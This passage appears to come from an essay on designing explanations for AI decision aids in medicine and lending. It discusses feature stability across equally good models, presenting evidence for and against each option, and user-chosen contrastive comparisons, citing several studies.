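Many features would probably fail such a check. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8% they had none in common. When one model used decision trees and the other was linear, the share with at least one difference rose to 87.6%. These comparisons between models do not show whether people decide better when they see only the stable features.

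The check can also hide a measurement that every good model depends on. In the earlier example of lactate stored in two fields, neither field matters in every good model, so a rule that shows only features that always matter would leave out lactate. The hospital could avoid this by treating the two fields as one feature, but it would have to know which fields belong together.

Practitioners also have to decide how well a model must perform to be included in the comparison, and which types of model to consider. A looser standard admits more models and usually leaves fewer stable features. A hospital that did not want to mention a feature could add models that ignore it until the feature no longer counted as stable. A lender must report the factors scored by the model it actually used, so it could not omit a principal reason just because other good models would not have used it.

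### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, who wrote the 2017 survey on explanation, proposed a larger change in 2023, which he called "evaluative AI". He argued that decision aids should give evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending one answer and defending it.

For the frail man in the earlier example, the software could show that living alone makes a return more likely and that his mild infection makes intensive care or death less likely, instead of printing "admit". Both doctors would see the fact that matters to them, and neither would have to accept the software's weighting of it. The software would still need definite outcomes, because it cannot present living alone as evidence that he "needs admission" without a definition of need.

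*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a related idea with answers from language models. Participants who did not already know how to solve a problem judged the answers most accurately, and were least likely to trust a wrong one, when they saw arguments both for and against them. A summary of the model's reasoning was the worst explanation for these participants, although it worked well for people who could solve the problem themselves. The results are encouraging, but the system still gave people an answer to judge, whereas Miller wants them to start with the options.

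People may also find conflicting evidence hard to use. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants sometimes saw an explanation based on an item's content that conflicted with one based on its social context. Most relied mainly on one of the two, and a few became less sure of their decision. Less confidence might be appropriate in an unclear case, although a doctor with other patients waiting would still have to make a decision.

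A system that gives evidence on both sides also has to choose which evidence to show. Showing five reasons for admission and one against could sway a doctor toward admission even if the reason against were the strongest. Showing three on each side would look fair but could make a weak case seem as good as a strong one.

### Letting people choose the question

Another design lets people choose the comparison themselves. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose loan application a model rejects. She compares herself with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The loan she asks for is larger than that group's average, but this slightly helps her application. The length of the loan, about twice the group's average, counts against her.

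Ruth now knows that a shorter loan might be approved. If she cannot afford the higher payments, she can compare herself with successful applicants who had longer loans and look for something else to change. She can repeat this as often as she likes.

Letting people choose the comparison themselves could also prevent misunderstandings. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software system more when they received contrastive explanations of its actions than when they received full ones, but they did not consistently prefer the contrastive ones. In one scenario, the explanation compared the system's way of flipping a pancake with throwing it into the air, and so left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. The researchers suspect that participants had never considered throwing it, so the explanation answered a question they did not have.

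A user who can choose the comparison group can keep changing it until the explanation supports what she already wants to do. For example, a doctor who wants to send a patient home could try different groups until his lactate no longer looked important, and every explanation she saw might still be faithful to the model. A hospital could discourage this by recording which comparisons she viewed or by always showing a standard one first.

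A standard comparison would also help the many users who do not want to choose which features a system explains. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* suggests giving people that choice, but participants in its study often paid little attention even to explanations that required no choice. If doctors behave the same way, most will see only the software's default explanation, and the hospital will still have to decide which question that explanation should answer.
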